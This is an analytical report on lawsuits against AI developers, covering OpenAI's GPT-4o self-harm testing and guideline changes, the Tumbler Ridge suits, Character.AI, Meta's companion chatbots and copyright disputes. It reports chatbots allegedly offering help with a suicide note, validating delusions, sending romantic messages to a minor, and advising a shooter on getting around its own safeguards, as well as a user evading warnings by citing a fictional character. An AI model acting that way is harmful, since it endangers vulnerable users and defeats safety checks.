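The Raines have better evidence about self-harm testing. In August 2025 OpenAI published test results for a newer model, GPT-5, alongside scores for GPT-4o. According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored 100 percent in the self-harm instructions category when each test was a single question, but only 73.5 percent when the test was a longer conversation. They infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before launching it. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable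 in long interactions."

These statements from OpenAI are good evidence that GPT-4o had a weakness relevant to the way Adam used it. It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The company wrote in the blog post that it had learned of the problem "over time", and the Raines allow that this may have happened after the launch. A record of the self-harm tests that OpenAI ran in spring 2024 would help settle the timing.

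### OpenAI's answer

Long before the Raines sued, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held defended the launch, telling the Post in 2024 that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for OpenAI's teams and said the company would allow more time for testing in the future.

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. The company stated that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. That claim addresses the Raines' complaint more directly than a defense of the catastrophic-risk tests would. But an answer, like a complaint, only presents one side's position. To persuade a jury, OpenAI would need to produce the test records or a witness who worked on the tests.

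OpenAI's answer, as reported, was mostly about Adam rather than the company. It argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, citing terms that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that has largely shielded online platforms from lawsuits but whose application to AI products is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. He had also told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it.

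The figure of 100 may well be accurate, but that would not refute the Raines' claims, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between. Adam's parents say he got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". His earlier suicidal thoughts matter more to the question of what caused his death, but they have no bearing on how carefully OpenAI tested the model.

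In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial service, and for photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment. The same line of defense helps explain the request. OpenAI has argued that people around Adam failed to respond to obvious signs of distress, and guests might know about his state of mind or other troubles in his life. Discovery can thus expose plaintiffs' private lives too, and grieving parents may settle, or never sue, to spare their friends from it.

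In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to seek only information relevant to the case. It also argued that the Raines had quoted selectively from the chats, and said it had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. In a December update, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

### The rules on self-harm

The Raines' second claim concerns the written guidelines in which OpenAI describes how ChatGPT should behave. The family's lawyers compared three versions.

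The July 2022 version listed self-harm as inappropriate content, along with hate, harassment and malware. The assistant was to refuse requests for such content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A teenager who tells the chatbot that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content, and the quoted passage gives no clear instruction for answering him.

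On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with a document called the Model Spec. For conversations about mental health, the new rules told the assistant to give users "a space" to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable. The rules also said it "should not change or quit the conversation". In their complaint, the Raines describe this as the end of the refusal rule, but they also write that the Model Spec still commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI wanted the chatbot to keep talking about a user's feelings while refusing to help with an attempt.

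That distinction is hard to apply to someone who hides his purpose. The Raines point out that in the Model Spec, OpenAI also told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and, on their account, forbade it to ask users to clarify what they meant. A model following those instructions could easily accept a story about a fictional character.

In the revision of February 12, 2025, about two months before Adam died, OpenAI covered self-harm under "Take extra care in risky situations" rather than in the section on "disallowed content". The assistant was to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The guidance on mental health became longer and somewhat softer. The assistant was now to "gently encourage" users to consider seeking more support, when appropriate, never change or quit the conversation, and avoid normalizing harmful behavior.

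The lawyers' summary of the amendment, *News Alert* (2025), overstates this last change. It says OpenAI downgraded its prohibition on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care, but the amended complaint itself states that the February version said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI loosened the rules, most clearly by telling the chatbot to stay in the conversation, but it did not permit the chatbot to assist a suicide.

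The Raines argue that ChatGPT followed the new rules when it offered to help with a suicide note, because it acknowledged Adam's feelings, reassured him and kept him talking. It is at least as plausible that the model broke the rule against enabling self-harm. In that case the fault would lie more in how OpenAI trained and tested the model than in the guidelines. Only training records could show how closely the training and the guidelines were connected.

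The lawyers also cite changes in Adam's own use. In January 2025 he had a few dozen chats a day, and 1.6 percent of them contained self-harm language. By April he had about 300 a day, and 17 percent did. The increase followed the February revision, but a suicidal teenager may get worse for many reasons, and the lawyers offer no comparison with other users.

The lawyers' summary links to copies of the three versions on OpenAI's own websites. None came from discovery, and anyone could have compared them without a lawsuit. The documents are therefore hard to dispute as evidence of what OpenAI wanted its chatbot to do, but they are much weaker evidence of why the company changed its mind. The Raines say OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged for longer, but they cite no internal message saying so. The February revision, as they quote it, refers to "maximizing users' autonomy", which is a different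 aim. OpenAI could also argue that a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis feeling abandoned.

The Raines allege, again on information and belief, that internal reports and test data recorded a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises between the two changes. If such reports exist, they would be far more revealing than the published rules, because they could show what OpenAI knew when it revised the rules in February.

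The lawyers say the amendment "changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct." A company acts recklessly if it knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, for example by launching a product after hurried tests. To allege intentional misconduct, the family had to point to a deliberate choice. A rewritten rule fits that description better than a tight schedule because somebody had to draft and approve the new wording.

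The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) and the amended version list the same seven legal claims, from defective design to wrongful death. But proof of deliberate wrongdoing would strengthen a request for punitive damages, which California law reserves for malice, oppression or fraud. The published rules are only partial evidence of such wrongdoing. OpenAI obviously changed them on purpose, but that does not mean it intended to hurt users or knew that the change would hurt them.

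### Repeated allegations in later suits

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o without adequate attention to safety. Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin were among the plaintiffs. Irwin came to believe in a theory that would let people travel faster than light and spent a total of 63 days in psychiatric facilities. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), his lawyers blame Altman's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". Their account closely resembles the Raines', and both complaints describe the harm as "not a glitch" and "the predictable result" of deliberate design choices.

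Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the launch-party quotation and again attributes it to an employee. It also repeats the claims that Altman overruled his safety team and that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a single week.

Lawyers have good reason to reuse such passages, since the suits concern the same model and launch, but each repetition relies on the same newspaper article and its few anonymous sources. Irwin's case also takes the allegation far from its origin, using tests meant to detect help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks to explain a man's delusions about physics. The number of suits gives some indication of how many people believe that ChatGPT harmed them, and their chat histories are separate evidence about the product, but the suits add almost no evidence about the decisions inside OpenAI in May 2024.

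Some complaints from 2026 also use evidence from Musk's lawsuit, including statements by Sutskever and Murati about Altman's honesty. These statements mostly concern how Altman treated colleagues and directors in 2023. Murati's own testimony could help the families more than these statements. If the Post's account is right, she helped agree on the fallback plan for GPT-4o and could testify directly about the testing schedule.

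The families' best chance of obtaining new evidence is to have their cases handled together. On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered coordination of 13 suits, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination puts separate suits before one judge without merging them into a single claim. The *Order Re* (2026), which granted coordination under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", lists Raine, Brooks and Irwin among others. The plaintiffs can now share discovery, so OpenAI might hand over its records on GPT-4o once instead of fighting over them in every case.

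The order initially delayed the cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits and reports that Murphy paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that the court had not yet assigned one and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. The company asked the public to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged in court.

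The number of cases kept growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private complaints in the same October week that eight states sued the company. Tech Justice Law (2026) had filed three of its own in San Francisco by October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By December 1, the coordinated proceeding included 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold a frontier developer responsible.

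At least one related suit is proceeding separately. It concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate sued in state court, and that case joined the coordinated group. Soelberg's own estate filed the separate suit, which OpenAI tried and failed to halt, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

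No internal OpenAI document from discovery in the coordinated cases appears to have become public. The Raines instead cited a June 2025 hearing transcript from the copyright litigation against OpenAI to argue that the company could have made ChatGPT end conversations about suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI had explained at the hearing that it trains its models to stop when an answer would be harmful and to block the reproduction of copyrighted works. This supports the claim that OpenAI had the technical means to intervene, though it does not show how well the same methods would have recognized a suicidal user.

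### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured dozens more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died by suicide. The attacker had used ChatGPT. Victims, relatives and the province have sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California, mainly over what the company should have done before the attack.

The Wall Street Journal reported soon after the attack that OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and debated whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. If the report is right, staff probably exchanged written messages during the debate, and these would reveal more about OpenAI's internal practice than anything the Raines have quoted. They could show what staff had read, who made the decision and what standard they applied. So far, the public knows about the debate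 from journalists rather than from records produced in court.

A settlement might have kept such records private. In September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused them by walking away from mediation, which he called "inexcusable and disgraceful", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Eby was not neutral, since the province planned to join the litigation. The failure of the talks made it more likely that the plaintiffs would eventually obtain the company's files.

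The first major fight over secrecy concerned the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to keep them sealed, but a judge ordered their release in December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). In her December 3 ruling, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. She considered a blanket request particularly inappropriate because the media had already made many of the conversations known (Faisal, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026). Mother Jones, for example, had reported that ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to get around its own safeguards (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

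OpenAI had also relied, unsuccessfully, on the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that restricts what service providers may disclose about their users' messages. Corley set the release for December 8 and allowed only the narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, which cover tactical advice, guidance on making weapons or explosives, and some identifying details.

The ruling makes it harder for a developer to keep a whole set of chats secret once they are part of a court file. It does not give access to OpenAI's internal files. Employees' messages about an account are a separate kind of record from chat logs, and the company can raise other objections to disclosing them, such as privilege.

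The families in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. According to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report, the company argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police and that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person.

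OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These counts support its argument that the safeguards often worked, but they do not show how many dangerous requests the model answered. They may also help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals for one user look like a warning that the company could have noticed, although the refusals do not mean that any employee saw the conversations.

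If the court grants the motion, the suits could end before OpenAI has to produce its employees' messages about the account.

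## Companion chatbots: the Character.AI suits and the Meta documents

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death survived a motion to dismiss, the stage at which OpenAI hopes to end the Tumbler Ridge cases. The judge's ruling in May 2025 meant Garcia could obtain records from the chatbot company Character.AI and from Google. The parties settled less than eight months later, and no internal record from the case appears to have become public. New Mexico's attorney general took a suit against Meta to trial, and his office filed Meta employees' messages about chatbots and children with the court.

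### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI runs an app where users talk to AI characters, some based on real people and others on fiction. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, grew attached to a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. According to his parents' lawyers at Tech Justice Law, characters on the app sent him romantic messages, and one urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with "other women". He died by suicide in 2024, at age 14, immediately after a character told him to "come home" to her.

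That October, Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company in federal court in Florida. Garcia (2024) began *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* by accusing AI developers in general of deliberately giving their systems humanlike qualities "to obfuscate between fiction and reality". She also alleged that Character.AI had "knowingly and intentionally designed" its software to appeal to minors and exploit them, Fortune (2025) reported. Anyone who opened the app could see that the characters were humanlike, but to prove that the company had aimed them at children, Garcia would have needed internal records, such as design documents or the data staff had on users' ages.

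Garcia's case against Google included events from before the app existed. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, Google's conversational AI model, and left in 2021 after Google reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had developed. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025). If Google held the chatbot back because its staff thought it dangerous, the founders probably knew of the danger when they started their own company. But Google could also have worried about accuracy, cost or embarrassment. An internal review from 2021 would help show why Google refused, and may have been the most valuable document Garcia could request.

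In August 2024, Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Fortune (2026). The deal came after Sewell's death and so cannot have contributed to it, but Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had already been "instrumental" in developing the product. Google's spokesperson José Castañeda called the two companies "completely separate" and said Google never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. In court, Google argued that its supposed roles as investor, cloud provider and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the harm. Neither reply addresses what Google's staff had concluded about the founders' earlier chatbot.

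Insurance Journal (2025) also cited a report by The Information that Google had warned Character.AI in early 2024 it might remove the app from its Play store over concerns about teenagers' safety. Character.AI reportedly strengthened its filters in response. The report relied on one unnamed former employee, but both companies would probably have written messages about such a warning, which plaintiffs could seek in discovery.

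There was less evidence about internal testing. Lawyers suing Character.AI tested its public chatbots and reported that the chatbots broke the company's terms of service. Such tests can show how a released product behaves, but not which tests the company ran before release or what staff did with the results.

### The free-speech ruling

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what the chatbots write. On May 21, 2025, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. She left the defense open for later in the case and found that Character.AI could also invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s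 Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported that Google had to stay in the case too.

In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE called the ruling's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory" and noted that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. A company that loses its motion to dismiss therefore usually has to hand over records in discovery before a higher court considers its defense, and can avoid this mainly by settling.

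### What the settlement left unseen

Garcia reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center, issued a joint statement about continuing to work together on young people's safety.

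The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement seems to have taken much longer to complete, because *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the dismissal to October.

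The public therefore never learned why Google had refused to release the founders' chatbot, how Character.AI had tested its characters with teenagers in mind, or who handled the reported Play store warning. Regulators could still ask such questions. *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (Axios, 2025) reports that the FTC had demanded information from seven companies about chatbots used by children. But the families no longer had a reason to give a court any records they had obtained.

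Another parent accused Character.AI of trying to keep a family's case out of court. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the parent said the company had insisted on arbitration, in which a privately hired arbitrator replaces a judge, and then refused to take part once the family filed. The parent also said that Character.AI had forced the family's child to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, and was "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view". This is one side's account of the dispute.

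### What the bankruptcy disclosed

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. The families' settlement could stay private, but a judge must approve a sale in bankruptcy, and creditors and others with a stake must have a chance to object. Character.AI therefore had to file its bidding rules and sale contracts. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) directs readers to a website where anyone can download them.

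The filings show who wanted to buy the company's technology, at what price and on what terms, but reveal much less about how its staff designed or tested the chatbots. According to Jones, who draws on the states' filings, Character.AI did tell its proposed buyer that it kept records of where the transferred training data for each model came from, and which consents and policies applied to that data. A plaintiff who suspected the company of training models on children's chats could now ask for those records specifically. Garcia's settlement revealed nothing comparable, and Jones notes that nobody outside the company knows whether it trained its models on Sewell's chats.

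The company's description of its records is still only a seller's statement to a buyer. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the 60-page contract that the platform's first proposed buyer signed in November. In it, Character.AI gave assurances about users' consent, age checks, minors and dealings with attorneys general. All of these assurances expired at closing, so the buyer would probably have had no remedy if it later found one to be false.

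Attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' chats. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data. It puts the number of minors whose chats were up for auction at 2.1 million. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said in a statement, "Children trusted these chatbots with their innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (quoted in Giella, 2026: *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In an earlier filing, the states described a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep whatever the user shared "just between you and me". This helps explain why users might have expected confidentiality, although a chatbot's improvised promise is not company policy.

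On November 20 the attorneys general asked Judge Brendan Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on it. As precedent, they cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy algorithms built from improperly obtained data, including children's data that the weight-loss company WW International had collected through its Kurbo app. Jones supports the request, arguing that a model may retain personal information after the company deletes the original chats.

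Before the auction, a draft contract had left out all nine conditions the states wanted, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), and Shannon had overruled their objections to the bidding rules in early November. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, including its AI models, at over $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain other assets, for $20 million. Adult users' chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not, which was a partial concession to the states. The announcement does not mention excluding any model trained on minors' chats. Both sales needed court approval,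 with a hearing due on December 7 and 8.

Character.AI also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that anyone it owes must seek payment from the bankrupt company, including the sale proceeds, and not from the buyer. The November contract also required the court to find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before closing. A family that had not yet sued over a 2025 conversation would then compete with other creditors for limited funds. Few lawyers would pay for years of discovery on those terms, so records about the company's past conduct may be even less likely to surface.

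It is less clear what will happen to the records. The announcement does not mention employees' emails or the results of safety tests. Minors' chats pose a particular problem because deleting them is the most obvious way to protect them, but they are also evidence. Kentucky's attorney general has accused Character.AI of using children's personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model while hiding that it did so. Unless somebody preserves the chats, that claim and others like it could become harder to prove.

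### Meta's internal messages

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had not yet released its AI companions, which are chatbots built for ongoing personal, sometimes romantic, conversation. When Torrez later asked for records about them, Meta objected that chatbots were outside the scope of the case and that the request was "entirely infeasible" with two months left to gather evidence. Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on November 7, 2025, Axios reported.

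On January 26, 2026, a New Mexico filing made some of Meta's internal emails and messages public. The table below draws on Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

| Date | Writer | Content | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, and Antigone Davis, global safety head | Meta should not let adults create romantic characters under 18; Davis wrote that "it sexualizes minors" | Whether Zuckerberg saw their objections |
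| February 2024 | An employee whose name is redacted | Zuckerberg wanted "explicit" conversations blocked for at least younger teens, and no romance between adults and underage characters | Whether the employee relayed his views accurately, and what he wanted for older teens |
| February 20, 2024 | Unnamed author of a meeting summary | Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and "racier conversation" for adults | What staff had proposed |
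| March 2024 | One employee to another | Staff "pushed hard for parental controls", but leaders of the AI group cited a "Mark decision" | Whether those leaders described the decision correctly |
| Not reported | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions; was that "really what we want these products to be known for"? | Whether anyone acted on the warning |

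The messages are strong evidence that senior staff had misgivings, because Sinha, Davis and Clegg wrote down their own opinions at the time. They are weaker evidence about Zuckerberg, who wrote none of them. The message about parental controls is a secondhand account of his decision, based on what other managers had said.

Torrez's office said the documents showed that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations, but that is only partly right. Sinha and Davis objected to offering adults romantic characters who were underage, and the employee whose name was redacted reported that Zuckerberg opposed those too. The more damaging claims are that he refused parental controls and that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 could use. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents" and pointed, fairly, to Zuckerberg's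 reported instructions to protect younger users. His reply, as Reuters reported it, did not address parental controls.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that under Meta's chatbot guidelines, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta responded that this approval had been an error. The messages make a simple drafting mistake seem less likely, because they show senior staff arguing about romantic chatbots and minors more than a year earlier. Shortly before the messages became public, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

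Timing probably explains much of why the public knows more about Meta than about Character.AI. Torrez was a week from trial and had strong reason to put his best documents before the court, and he had no grieving family to protect from further questioning. Garcia settled before she had to present evidence to a jury. The absence of similar messages from Character.AI is therefore not evidence that its staff raised fewer concerns. Even in New Mexico, the trial could have gone ahead without the chatbot records if the court had sided with Meta in a late procedural ruling on their relevance.

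The trial added less about chatbots. Its first phase, before a jury, focused on whether Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms, and it is unclear whether the jurors saw the chatbot messages. In March, they found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second phase without a jury and ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance.

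In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid supported his findings on Instagram's recommendations with Meta's own documents, including a 2019 report that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". But for his finding that harmful engagement extends to sexualized use of Meta's chatbots, he cited only testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse them. That finding concerns what the chatbots can do and does not establish who at Meta approved them for minors or why.

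Biedscheid ordered Meta, under a five-year decree, to pay $567 million toward repairing the harm and to add safeguards for its AI chatbots, according to Hay, Knauth and Jones. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. Meta has said it will appeal.

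## Copyright and trade-secret suits: how models are built and how staff work

A year before New Mexico filed Meta's chatbot messages in court, authors suing the company over copyright made public another set of messages in which its engineers discussed downloading pirated books. The authors alleged that the downloading itself was illegal, so they did not have to show that a Meta model had injured anyone, and records of internal work were central to their case.

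In an injury suit, the plaintiff has to connect a company's internal decision to the injury. The Raines, for example, need to show that hurried tests or looser rules contributed to Adam's death. A copyright owner, by contrast, has the exclusive right to copy a work, so a developer that copies a book onto its own server without permission may infringe that right even if no customer ever sees the text. Similarly, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue a rival for improperly acquiring a secret, even if the rival hasn't yet sold anything based on it.

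Developers usually defend against copyright claims by arguing that their copying was "fair use", an exception that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Authors can therefore ask for records of why staff wanted the books and whether the company considered paying for them. What staff knew also affects damages, because a court can generally award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

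Authors suing over copyright can demand download logs and emails about licenses, but they would struggle to explain why they need the results of a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

### Anthropic's permanent library

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled on whether fair use covered the company's copying. His order in *Bartz v. Anthropic* describes in detail how Anthropic gathered its training data.

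In early 2021, Alsup wrote, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June, Mann downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" of pirated books. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, another shadow library. The company knew that the books from all three sources were pirated. According to Alsup, it could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

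Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept the files. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey contacted publishers about licenses and let the conversations lapse. The company then spent many millions of dollars on print books, often used. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

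The scans and the pirated files went into a central library that Anthropic meant to keep forever. Staff chose parts of it for training and kept the rest. Alsup held that training was fair use, and so was scanning books the company had bought, but he treated the library as a separate use. He rejected the fair use defense for the pirated library copies, including those Anthropic never used to train a model, which means a developer can be liable for files that contributed nothing to any product.

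Few of the other cases have produced a judge's account of internal conduct like this one. The jury in Musk's case decided only whether he had sued in time, and the New Mexico judge relied on an outside expert for the finding about Meta's chatbots. But Alsup was ruling on a motion for summary judgment, so he worked from documents and depositions and had to resolve factual disputes in the authors' favor. His account is therefore slightly weaker evidence than findings made after a trial, though this matters little here because the two sides argued mainly about whether the downloads were legal, not whether they had happened.

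The order reveals much less about which books went into which model than about what Anthropic had collected. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet of the data mixes used to train various models, but in April 2025 it "clawed back" the document, demanding its return on the grounds that it should not have been produced. The two sides were still fighting over the spreadsheet when Alsup ruled.

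Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Alsup preliminarily approved in September 2025. It covered about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. For the same works, a jury could have awarded anywhere from about $360 million, the statutory minimum, to about $72 billion, the maximum for willful infringement. That risk gave Anthropic a reason to settle even though it had won the argument about training.

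Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. It promised to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, except any it had a duty to preserve. Because the case settled, neither Mann nor Amodei would have to testify about the library before a jury.

### Who approved LibGen at Meta

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta in 2023 over the books it used to train its Llama models. Meta wanted to keep much of what the plaintiffs' lawyers found under seal. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused one of Meta's sealing requests, writing that it was "designed to avoid negative publicity" and not to protect sensitive business information.

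Some messages made public in *Kadrey v. Meta* show staff objecting. In October 2022, a researcher wrote, "I don't think we should use pirated material." In April 2023, the engineer Nikolay Bashlykov wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". People who download a file by torrenting usually also upload pieces of it to others. Bashlykov ended the line with a smiling emoji, so he may have been half joking, but he later raised the same concern seriously, warning that sharing the files outside the company "could be legally not OK".

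Like the chatbot messages, these are strong evidence of what the employees thought. The evidence about who gave permission is less direct. In an email to Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, the product director Sony Theakanath discussed several options, including using LibGen only internally. Theakanath wrote that the generative AI team "has been approved to use LibGen" for Llama 3 after an escalation to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. One condition of the approval was that Meta would not disclose its use of the dataset.

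Zuckerberg said in a deposition that he hadn't really heard of LibGen. His testimony and the email could both be true if somebody asked him about pirated or unlicensed books in general, and staff then treated his answer as permission to use a particular collection. Chhabria's June 2025 opinion gives the email some support, recounting that Meta decided to use the LibGen books after it had failed to obtain licenses and had escalated the matter to Zuckerberg. It is fairly safe to conclude that the question reached Zuckerberg, but not that he knew which library his staff had in mind.

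The authors suing Meta also used its records to estimate that it had torrented at least 81.7 terabytes from shadow libraries. A Meta manager testified that the company had changed its settings to upload as little as possible. His testimony helps Meta argue that it shared little, but it also shows that staff knew torrenting could distribute the books to strangers.

Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the authors had offered almost no evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. He stressed that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general, and the ruling left unresolved the claim that Meta had illegally distributed books while torrenting them. The ruling has little bearing on the messages' credibility, since Chhabria did not have to disbelieve them to rule for Meta.

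### Deleted data in the Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models. Other news organizations and groups of authors filed similar suits, and in 2025 the federal courts brought many of them together in New York for pretrial proceedings. Much of what the public has learned about OpenAI's practices from these suits comes from arguments over what the company deleted.

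The authors' dispute with OpenAI concerns two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which made up 16 percent of the training mix for its 2020 model GPT-3. OpenAI deleted both in 2022, before the suits began. It first told the authors that it had stopped using them, then argued that its reasons for the deletion were privileged. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI could not offer that explanation and also withhold its reasons as privileged. She ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some from a Slack channel originally named "excise-libgen". OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal.

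OpenAI's statements confirm that it deleted the datasets. The channel's name suggests that staff connected at least some of the data with LibGen, but it does not show why they wanted the data deleted. They may have feared lawsuits or simply followed a lawyer's advice to remove material of doubtful origin.

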